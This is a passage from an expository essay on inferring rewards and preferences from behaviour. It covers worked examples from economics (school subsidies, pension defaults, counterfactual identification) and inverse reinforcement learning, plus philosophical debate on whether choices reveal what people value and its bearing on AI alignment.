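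A modeller can use differences in child wages to forecast the effect of a school attendance payment that nobody in the data has received. A child at school isn't earning, so the payment makes school cheaper relative to work, much as a lower child wage would. Suppose 70% of children attend in villages where a child can earn 60 pesos a week, and 80% attend in otherwise similar villages where a child can earn 40. A payment of 20 pesos a week in the first group should raise attendance to 80%. If parents value a peso of subsidy only half as much as a peso of lost wages, a softmax choice model predicts 75%.

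Wolpin and Todd report that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. They also used the model to find a different payment schedule that should raise average schooling by more at a similar cost. That second result is a forecast that would be tested only if a government tried the schedule.

In one respect this is stronger evidence than the BART result, because families outside the programme show what would have happened without the payments. A general rise in school attendance would therefore not be mistaken for an effect of the subsidy. But the forecast is about how parents respond to money, and parents can respond the same way for different reasons. One mother may want her daughter to be educated for its own sake, while another hopes her daughter will earn more and send money home. If both give up the same wages to keep a daughter in school, the same payment affects their decisions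 equally. But news that the local factory no longer hires school leavers would affect the second mother's decision much more.

### Moving a learned reward to a new simulation

In machine learning, an influential early test came from Fu and colleagues in 2018, who proved the result about rewards for states alone. Their method, adversarial IRL, learns a function with two parts:

g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s).

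The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. They can absorb the ambiguous part of the reward, so that g can stay close to what the demonstrator wants. When the researchers changed the environment, they discarded h and trained a new agent on g alone.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target in a maze, and the researchers moved the gap in the wall to the other side. An agent trained with the inferred reward did almost as well in the new maze as one trained with the true reward. In the other experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to run, and the researchers disabled two of its legs. The damaged robot learned to move when trained with the inferred reward, but it scored well below one trained with the true reward. Copying the old behaviour failed in both experiments, and so did training with inferred rewards that depended on actions as well as states.

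This was good evidence that a reward can transfer where imitation fails. But the demonstrators were computer agents trained to maximise a known reward, so the experiments did not test whether people plan as the method assumes. Later theory, such as Skalse and Abate's proofs about changed environments, has mostly shown how restrictive the conditions for such transfer are.

Evidence from real travellers about how well these models predict behaviour when circumstances change is also limited. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, reviewed research on route choice and daily schedules up to August 2026. They found the strongest evidence for tasks such as planning across a whole network and filling in incomplete journeys. They found limited evidence about actual interventions or about moving a model from one network to another.

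### What Google Maps measured

The Google Maps model shows how well a reward can predict routes without such evidence. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. They then checked how often the model's preferred route matched the one the traveller had taken on trips not used for fitting. They reported a match rate 16 to 24% higher than that of an earlier model, which added penalties to the estimated travel time. These gains are relative, so if the earlier model had matched 50 trips in 100, a 16% gain would mean matching 58.

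This is strong evidence for the predictive claim when the roads stay the same. The model is so large because it has adjustable numbers for individual stretches of road, and these need not describe preferences. Barnes and colleagues give an example from Nottingham, where the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The model learned to favour the road, which corrected the route. Drivers there have no special fondness for the road, so the number made up for the map's mistake rather than describing a preference.

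Tran and colleagues point out that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of congestion, recording errors and unavailable routes. A traveller may also take a road because an app suggested it.

A reward value assigned to one stretch of road doesn't help predict whether people will use a road that hasn't been built yet. For that, the modeller needs weights on features such as time and distance, as McFadden used. To support claims beyond prediction on existing roads, researchers would have to fit the reward before a new toll or closure and then compare its forecast with the routes people chose afterwards.

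### Forecasts that every fitting reward shares

Some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which ones in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. One of their examples is a firm deciding when to enter and leave a market.

In a small example with invented numbers, a street trader decides each month whether to buy a cart if she has none, or whether to keep or sell the one she has. The discount factor is 0.9 and β is 1. In one account of her rewards, a cart costs 5, resells for 4 and earns 0.5 a month if she keeps it. In the other, it costs 1.4, has no resale value and earns 0.1 a month. Under both accounts, she has a 33% chance of buying in a month when she has no cart and a 31% chance of selling in a month when she has one.

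The second account is the first with a potential of 4 assigned to owning a cart. This takes 3.6 off the price when she buys the cart, subtracts 0.4 from her earnings each month she keeps it, and removes the resale value of 4 when she sells it. An economist who assumed that carts have no resale value would infer the second account. Such assumptions are common because data on resale values are rare, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that assuming no resale value makes the estimated cost of entry too low.

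The table shows how likely the trader is to buy a cart after each of four changes.

| Change | Cart costs 5 and resells for 4 | Cart costs 1.4 and has no resale value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| A grant of 1 for buying a cart | 46% | 46% |
| A rule that traders may never sell up | 14% | 14% |
| A grant of half the price | 65% | 42% |
| Thieves take a fifth of the carts each month from traders who carry on | 23% | 31% |

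The fixed grant adds 1 to the reward for buying in both accounts, so the differences between them still cancel. The ban on selling up removes an option without changing where the other options lead. A grant of half the price is worth 2.5 in one account and 0.7 in the other. If the trader's cart is stolen, she loses its resale value, which exists only in the first account.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. All rewards that fit the data predict the same behaviour after a change that adds known amounts to the rewards or removes an option. Their predictions generally differ if the change alters where actions lead, or if the researcher assigns one group of people the rewards of another. For other changes to the rewards, such as percentage subsidies, the predictions agree only under restrictive conditions that the researcher has to check against the data.

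Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-probability reward, which contains no foresight of its own, is enough for some of these forecasts. It correctly predicts how a softmax chooser will behave with fewer options, even if β also changes. It also gives the correct difference in total reward between two ways of behaving, provided that the discount factor and the results of actions stay the same. A modeller can therefore work out how much a trader gains by following one trading rule instead of another without knowing which account of her rewards is true.

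These results complicate the defenders' argument. If every reward in the set leads to the same forecast, the forecast is trustworthy, but its success can't be used to choose between the rewards. The PROGRESA payments are close to this case. Once a modeller has decided what a peso is worth to a family, the subsidy adds a known amount to the reward for attending school. A correct prediction then supports the model's account of how parents respond to money, but gives little evidence about which of the fitting rewards they have.

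### When the forecasts disagree

Forecasts are riskier when the candidate rewards predict different behaviour under the new circumstances. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined Paul Scott's model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. Scott had assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero. The researchers could reject this assumption once they added farmland resale prices as a measure of the land's value to its owners.

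The original and corrected models still gave the same forecast of how much land its owners would eventually plant if crops became permanently more profitable. But they disagreed about whether a rise in the cost of replanting, such as one caused by a fertiliser tax, would increase or reduce planting. The original model's success in predicting the response to crop returns would have been no reason to trust its forecast for the tax. The correction also depends on assumptions about how land markets work, because it uses resale prices to measure what land is worth to its owners.

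A modeller who can't choose between the rewards can report the whole range of forecasts. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) compute the lowest and highest result each policy could have under any reward that fits the data and satisfies some mild assumptions, such as that entering a market has a positive cost. If even the lowest result is good, the modeller can recommend the policy without knowing which reward is right.

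They applied this to a study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared three ways of subsidising exports. It found that subsidies tied to export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies for the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the study made, but only if we assume that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting doesn't vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidies for starting to export could turn out best.

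### Knowing what an agent wants but not what it believes

Knowing an agent's reward may not be enough to determine a single prediction of its behaviour when circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows what an agent is trying to maximise and can see its decisions and how well they turn out. The agent is right about what its decisions do in the familiar environment, but the observer doesn't know why the agent thinks they work.

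Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients have healthy blood pressure. All 40 recover with the new treatment, and 20 recover with the old one. The system must choose a treatment for people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 patients respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy, so the system could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would recover.

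The system may therefore expect between 40 and 100 recoveries from the new treatment and between 20 and 80 from the old one. The new treatment's expected advantage could be anywhere from −40 to 80 recoveries, so the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

If 80 of the 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and all 80 recovered under the new treatment but only 40 of them under the old, only 20 cases would be unseen. The system would expect at least 80 recoveries from the new treatment and at most 60 from the old, so it would choose the new one whatever else it believed. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value. If the bounds do not rule out a decision, some set of beliefs fits everything the observer has seen and makes that decision the best one.

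The bounds are narrower when the new circumstances resemble situations that were already common. This is reassuring for somebody who needs a forecast, but copying past behaviour is also most likely to do well in those circumstances.

### What a successful forecast rules out

A correct forecast is evidence against every explanation that predicted something else. The BART result, for example, is evidence against any set of weights that would have put 15% of commuters on the trains. But it doesn't help us choose between explanations that predicted 6%, and some of those can differ on what people want.

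Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 27% of days and drives on the rest. The real wait for the bus is 10 minutes. One modeller infers that she knows this and that each minute of waiting lowers the value of the bus to her by 0.2. Another infers that each minute lowers it by only 0.1, but that she believes waits are twice as long as they are. Either way, the wait lowers the value of the bus by 2, from 1 more than driving to 1 less.

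| Change | Dislikes waiting | Overestimates waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| The fare rises by 0.5 | 18% | 18% |
| Buses run twice as often, and the real wait falls to 5 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| A display at the stop shows the real wait of 10 minutes | 27% | 50% |

If the second modeller is right, the first can still perfectly forecast how the commuter will respond to the fare rise and the extra buses. The reward she inferred is wrong by a factor of two, but her mistake about the commuter's beliefs cancels that error. A transport company that relied on her model would buy more buses when a display would have had the same effect.

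A wrong planner can make up for a wrong reward in the same way. This happened in Shah and colleagues' simulations, where the model that best predicted behaviour after the walls moved had a nearly worthless reward. No change of circumstances can rule out the reversed explanation of the man with the umbrella, because the minus signs on its reward and its planner always cancel. Centaur's success on some unfamiliar tasks shows that a model can predict behaviour in new circumstances without a reward function.

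The modeller therefore has to consider the rival models when choosing the change. She should fit each serious rival, including one that only copies past behaviour, to the same data and record every forecast before the change happens. A correct forecast then supports her inferred reward over a particular rival only if that rival predicted noticeably different behaviour. For the commuter at the bus stop, the forecasts differ enough for the display but not for the fare rise.

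## Whether the reward behind a choice is what the person values

Suppose a modeller has ruled out every rival reward, and the one that remains predicts what a person will choose whenever circumstances change. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether the modeller then knows what the person values.

### Taking choices at face value

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that did not rely on pleasure or satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. The theory is testable because it implies that she will never buy the other basket when she can afford this one. Later economists worked out when a utility function can describe a whole record of purchases. That function serves as the reward function for someone who plans perfectly.

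Gul and Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economists make no claims about what goes on in people's heads, and that to say a policy makes someone better off means only that she would choose it. Evidence that the utility function matches nothing in the brain doesn't refute an economist who holds this view, because he claims only that the function predicts choices. But he has also given no reason to think that what someone would choose is good for her.

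Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that choices should guide policy because they are choices, whatever lies behind them. People usually know more about their own lives than officials do, and they have to live with the results. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) think that choices often mislead, but even they accept choices as a guide in simple cases. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, they see no reason to look elsewhere for her real preference.

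The argument is strongest when the person makes the choice herself. An assistant that books someone's holiday by maximising a fitted reward acts on a prediction of what she would choose, possibly among places she has never considered. If choices deserve respect because the person made them, a prediction of her choice deserves less respect, however accurate.

### Duty, manners and false beliefs

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people's choices can come from something other than preference. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he discusses the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who keep quiet out of duty act just as they would if each cared about the other's sentence. A modeller who inferred that they cared about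 each other would predict their behaviour correctly but be wrong about why they kept quiet.

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If news of torture makes a woman miserable and she campaigns against it, she acts partly from sympathy, since ending the torture would make her feel better. If the news leaves her own life no worse but she campaigns because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. Sen concludes that commitment breaks the link between what people choose and their own welfare. Her choice can still reflect her values, because many people would count such a cause among the things they value most. A reward fitted to her choices may therefore be a fair guide to her values even if it is a bad measure of her welfare.

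In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen describes a guest who politely leaves the last apple in a fruit bowl but takes an apple if there are two. Suppose he leaves a single apple 90% of the time and takes one of two apples 90% of the time. A softmax model that gives one reward to having an apple and another to having none can't fit both. With equal numbers of each case, its best fit is a 50% chance of taking an apple, which implies that he doesn't care whether he gets one, though he cares about both apples and manners. The modeller can fix this by treating "the last apple" as a separate option, but she has to know something about manners to think of it.

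Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that people's choices reveal their preferences only when we also know their beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with her. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman defines a preference as a person's overall ranking of two options after considering everything they think relevant. People can rank options this way even if they will never get to choose between them.

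A defender of revealed preference can answer that Romeo, who believed Juliet was dead, was choosing between death and life without her. Bernheim and Rangel allow this description because they define a person's options by the information available to that person. But a modeller who describes options this way needs evidence about what the person knows, and the choices don't always provide it.

### Joining a pension plan

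Retirement saving in the United States shows how much can depend on why someone made a choice. Many employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan into which workers pay part of their wages. Some enrol only workers who ask to join, while others enrol everyone automatically and let them leave.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that many more workers joined their employer's retirement plan when enrolment was automatic. A substantial share also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the employer had set, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. Beshears and colleagues report similar results from four companies that changed their rules. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to ask to join, compared with 86% to 96% when enrolment was automatic.

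Suppose 35% of workers are in a savings plan when they have to ask to join, and 90% of similar workers are in it when the company enrols them. A softmax choice model with β = 1 gives being in the plan a value of −0.62 for the first group and 2.20 for the second. The workers are alike and the plan is the same, so at least one of these numbers must include something besides the value of saving.

One possible explanation is the effort of changing the default. If being in the plan is worth v to a worker and that effort subtracts c, then v − c = −0.62 under the opt-in rule and v + c = 2.20 under automatic enrolment. Solving the two equations gives v = 0.79 for the plan and c = 1.41 for the effort of the paperwork.

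Alternatively, some workers may never look at the form. In that case, the gap between the two rates implies that 55% of workers are inattentive. The other 45% account for all the enrolments under the opt-in rule, so 78% of the attentive workers join, and the plan is worth 1.25 to them.

Workers may also take automatic enrolment as advice from an employer who has studied the matter. If they see no advice in an opt-in form, they value the plan itself at −0.62, and the apparent advice under automatic enrolment adds 2.82.

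| Why the default matters | Value of being in the plan | Share who would join if everyone had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.79 | 69% |
| Inattention | 1.25 | 78% |
| Advice | −0.62 without it, 2.20 with it | 35% |

All three explanations fit both enrolment rates perfectly. The last column suggests a test to compare them, which a company studied by Carroll and colleagues had in effect run. The company told new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join, and about 95% gave an answer. According to Beshears and colleagues, enrolment was between the rates under the other two rules, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. In the invented example, the effort explanation comes closest to that pattern. But a mixture of the three could also produce it, and a deadline may make people think about saving when they otherwise wouldn't have.

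Even if effort is the right explanation, the modeller still has to decide how much of the cost of 1.41 reflects what the person values. Time spent on forms is a real loss, but half an hour of paperwork can hardly matter nearly twice as much as a pension, so part of the cost is probably procrastination. At one company, two-thirds of the workers who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. An employer will leave workers unenrolled if it treats the full cost as a preference, but will enrol them if it treats most of the cost as procrastination.

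### From choices to interests

Beshears and colleagues define "normative preferences" as those that represent a person's actual interests. They expect choices to reveal these preferences poorly when people accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience, are the target of marketing, or must weigh the present against the future. A decision about a pension can involve all five conditions at once.

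One of their proposals closely resembles inverse planning. The economist fits a model that includes both preferences and sources of error, then adds explicit ethical rules for which fitted numbers should count. For instance, she might respect people's attitudes to risk but not their impatience. Such rules are normative assumptions like Armstrong's, and the economist has to defend them on grounds other than fit.

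They also suggest giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as holders with several years' experience, and each fee makes someone a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. The early fees therefore look like mistakes. This method works less well for retirement, because people don't retire repeatedly and learn from it.

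Averaging many people's choices can remove random errors but not shared ones. For example, workers often hold too much of their employer's stock, and in surveys they rate it on average as less risky than a diversified fund, so their average choice still reflects this mistake.

Because every method has weaknesses, Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments offer advice only when several methods give similar results, and leave people free to ignore it.

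### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel want a measure of welfare that never overrules a choice. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as defaults, the order of a list or the time of the decision. These conditions can affect what someone chooses, but a planner treats them as irrelevant to how good each option is. Option x counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

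This relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. A person offered all three must choose one, but she can't choose b while a is available, c while b is available, or a while c is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation that respects every choice can rank more options.

In the pension example, suppose that no worker would opt out if enrolled automatically but join if they had to ask. Then 35% of workers would be in the plan under either rule, so the plan is better for them. Another 10% would stay out under either rule, so it is worse for them. The remaining 55% would go along with whichever default the employer set, so the criterion can't be used to determine whether the plan is better for them.

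A good fit also doesn't show what a man values if he chooses at midnight to watch videos in bed but at breakfast would choose to lock his phone for the night. Bernheim and Rangel consider a conflict of this kind. Some people would trust the breakfast choice because he makes it away from temptation, while others would trust the midnight choice because he properly appreciates what he would be giving up only at that point. A planner can discard one of the choices, but the choices themselves don't show which one to discard.

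Bernheim later defended the approach by arguing that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both run into serious conceptual difficulties. Defining welfare by choice avoids these difficulties, but it supports no conclusion about more than half the workers in the example.

### Using bets to find mistaken beliefs

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) are more optimistic about separating preferences from mistakes. They accept that choices alone are not enough, but argue that with some added assumptions an economist can infer both what people want and how they fail to get it. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) sets out the idea at greater length. The economist offers people bets to find out what they believe, assuming they prefer more money to less. She compares these beliefs with the actual frequencies, then works out what people would have chosen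 if their beliefs had been correct.

The method could help show whether the commuter hates waiting for the bus or overestimates the wait. Suppose the bus nearly always comes after about 10 minutes, and a modeller lets her choose between getting $10 if the next one takes more than 15 minutes and getting $10 if it takes less. If she bets on the longer wait, she probably overestimates it. The modeller can then predict that she would take the bus more often if she knew the real wait.

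But she may bet on the longer wait because $10 would be some consolation for a bad morning. The modeller has to assume that money is worth the same to her whether the wait is long or short. Bets are also most useful when the actual frequencies are known, so a worker's mistake about how much she will enjoy retirement is much harder to find this way than a mistake about buses.

### The inner rational agent

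Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to removing errors from choices to recover what people really prefer. They think this approach depends on an implausible picture of the mind, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Behavioural economists study the shell in detail but assume that the agent inside has complete and consistent preferences.

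In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who had been given the mug and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

In a thought experiment that tests the idea of an inner agent, a man called Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has perfect information, attention, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless some rule of reasoning fixes how much health is worth in enjoyment, he may still find that neither is better overall. If he then takes the one at the front, as Joe would, he has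 made no error. Someone could insist that a rational person must rank the two, but SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking, and there would be no reason to attribute it to Joe.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When two energy companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. The pension plan is a harder case. Some of the 55% who follow the default may have no view about how much present comfort to give up for old age. If so, the value of 0.79 is an average across two rules and doesn't describe any preference these workers have.

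A defender of purification can reply that we correct for mistakes all the time without imagining an inner agent. When a man with a nut allergy orders satay, we say he wouldn't have ordered it if he had known it contained peanuts. This reply works well when we can name the mistake and it's clear what the person would do without it, but Joe's choice is not such a case.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a different reply that distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so it doesn't have to assume that people have an inner agent who reasons flawlessly. For example, a worker's attitudes clash if she wants a comfortable retirement, believes she must save now to have one, and doesn't intend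 to save. But she could remove the clash either by deciding to save or by lowering her hopes for retirement, and consistency doesn't favour either option.

Missing preferences are less of a problem for Hausman. He denies that satisfying someone's preferences is what makes their life go well, and treats preferences as evidence about well-being that is usually reliable when people are well informed and thinking clearly. When a preference is missing, there can still be a fact about what would be good for the person. An economist who takes this view needs other evidence in those cases, and an account of what well-being is.

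### Valuing something for what it leads to

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that a fitted reward can also be assigned to a means instead of the more basic value it serves. Miriam gets a flu vaccination only because she thinks it will help her avoid flu, so being vaccinated has instrumental value for her. Avoiding flu is the more basic value, and at the end of such a chain there must be something she values for itself, which philosophers call final or intrinsic value. An IRL algorithm fitted to her choice may simply assign reward to being vaccinated.

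De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the total value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of outcome o, and the sum is over the other outcomes x that o affects. The impact on x is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't, according to the person's beliefs.

Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Reducing the risk is then worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to her. If a sore arm is worth −0.5, being vaccinated has a total value of 1, and with β = 1 she accepts the vaccine 73% of the time. A modeller who treats the 1 as the reward for being vaccinated will fit her choices perfectly. Then a new strain appears, and Miriam learns that the vaccine doesn't work against it. The modeller still predicts 73%, but being vaccinated is now worth −0.5 to Miriam, and she accepts only 38%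 of the time.

De Font-Reaulx says that IRL recovers people's preferences, meaning the total values, rather than the reward those values come from. This criticism doesn't apply to every IRL model, since a modeller who includes flu among the states can give it a negative reward. But potential shaping can move that value onto the vaccination without changing which choices are best, so the modeller needs either a change such as the new strain or some evidence of why Miriam went to the clinic.

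If the modeller does get the structure right, she can learn about choices that Miriam has never faced. She can use Miriam's beliefs and the value Miriam puts on a sore arm to work back from a total value of 1 to the −10 for flu. She can then predict that a mask that halves the original 20% risk would be worth 1 to Miriam, apart from any discomfort. Similarly, De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because almost everyone values their health. He thinks that machines could infer people's attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes in the same way.

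No experiments have tested this proposal. It works best when an outcome threatens something that nearly everyone wants. It helps less with a new technology that would make people healthier but lonelier, because the modeller would need to know how people weigh health against loneliness and what they believe the technology will do. They may have no settled beliefs about something so unfamiliar.

### Preferences as the target of alignment

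Some AI researchers think preferences are the wrong target even when a model infers them correctly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise views they call preferentist. On these views, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, a utility function can represent those preferences, and an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies them as far as possible. Preferentists think a system that serves many people should aim to satisfy some combination of their preferences.

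One of their objections is that a utility function puts all values on a single scale, although some may have no common measure. Consider a woman deciding between a career in music and one in medicine. A small rise in a doctor's pay should settle the matter if she is indifferent, but it may not if she is torn because the two lives are good in such different ways. In both cases, a softmax model gives the two careers equal values and a 50% chance each. An assistant that relied on those values would treat a coin toss as an acceptable way to choose for her.

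They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. We already expect something like this from professionals. A good accountant helps clients with their aims but won't falsify the books, however strongly a client prefers it.

A preferentist can answer that a utility function may cover norms and roles as well as goods, just as a modeller can treat the last apple as a separate option. This is true, but the more freely she redescribes the options, the harder it is for any record of choices to contradict her. Even an assistant that follows the standards of its role still has to find out what its user wants, and inverse planning could supply evidence of this without setting the assistant's goal.

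*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the further difficulty that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. A system may satisfy preferences because it respects people or because it has changed what they want. Suppose a video app gradually teaches the man in bed to look forward to videos he once found dull. A reward fitted to his choices on recent evenings will predict what he chooses well, and the app will score highly for satisfying it. To detect this change, a modeller would need records from before he installed the app, and would still have to decide whether he had acquired a new taste or a bad habit.

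### Evidence for the endorsement claim

To show that someone would stand by the fitted reward, a modeller can start by correcting the person's mistaken beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks that it hardly affects his health. If he learns the truth and stops, the old reward depended on the mistake. If he keeps smoking, the result is harder to interpret, because he may have decided that smoking is worth the risk, he may be addicted, or he may not have taken in the news. Beshears and colleagues describe a study in which workers learned from a two-page survey that their employer would add to their pension contributions. Those who weren't in the plan still didn't join, including people who could have withdrawn the employer's money without penalty. This doesn't show that they didn't want the money.

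The modeller can also ask people for their reasons. Miriam could say in one sentence that she went to the clinic to avoid flu, while the modeller might need to observe many of her choices to infer this. Stated aims can also reveal a conflict that the fitted reward does not show. Beshears and colleagues report that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. These attempts are some evidence that the smokers meant what they said.

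But people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a test in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the far-right pair about four times as often as the far-left pair. The shoppers said they chose based on quality, and none mentioned position. People may also give reasons that make them look good. A reason is more credible if it predicts something new, as Miriam's does when the vaccine stops working.

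Finally, the modeller can show people what she has inferred and ask whether they accept it after thinking it over. Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, once tested his own choices in this way. When he first saw the Allais paradox, he made the same pair of choices as many other people, which violated his own theory. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, which made it clear that the two gambles in each pair differed only if one of the first 11 tickets was drawn. He decided that his original choices contained an error and reversed one of them.

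Savage's second answer seems more likely than his first to be his considered view. But he had chosen a presentation that made his theory look attractive, and he admitted that the original choices still appealed to him. A presentation that dwelt on how it would feel to lose a guaranteed fortune might have led him back to his first answer. The modeller can guard against this by having advocates of both answers make their case, and by asking again some weeks later. If the person's answer depends on who spoke last, he may, like SuperReasoner at the counter, have no settled preference for her to discover.
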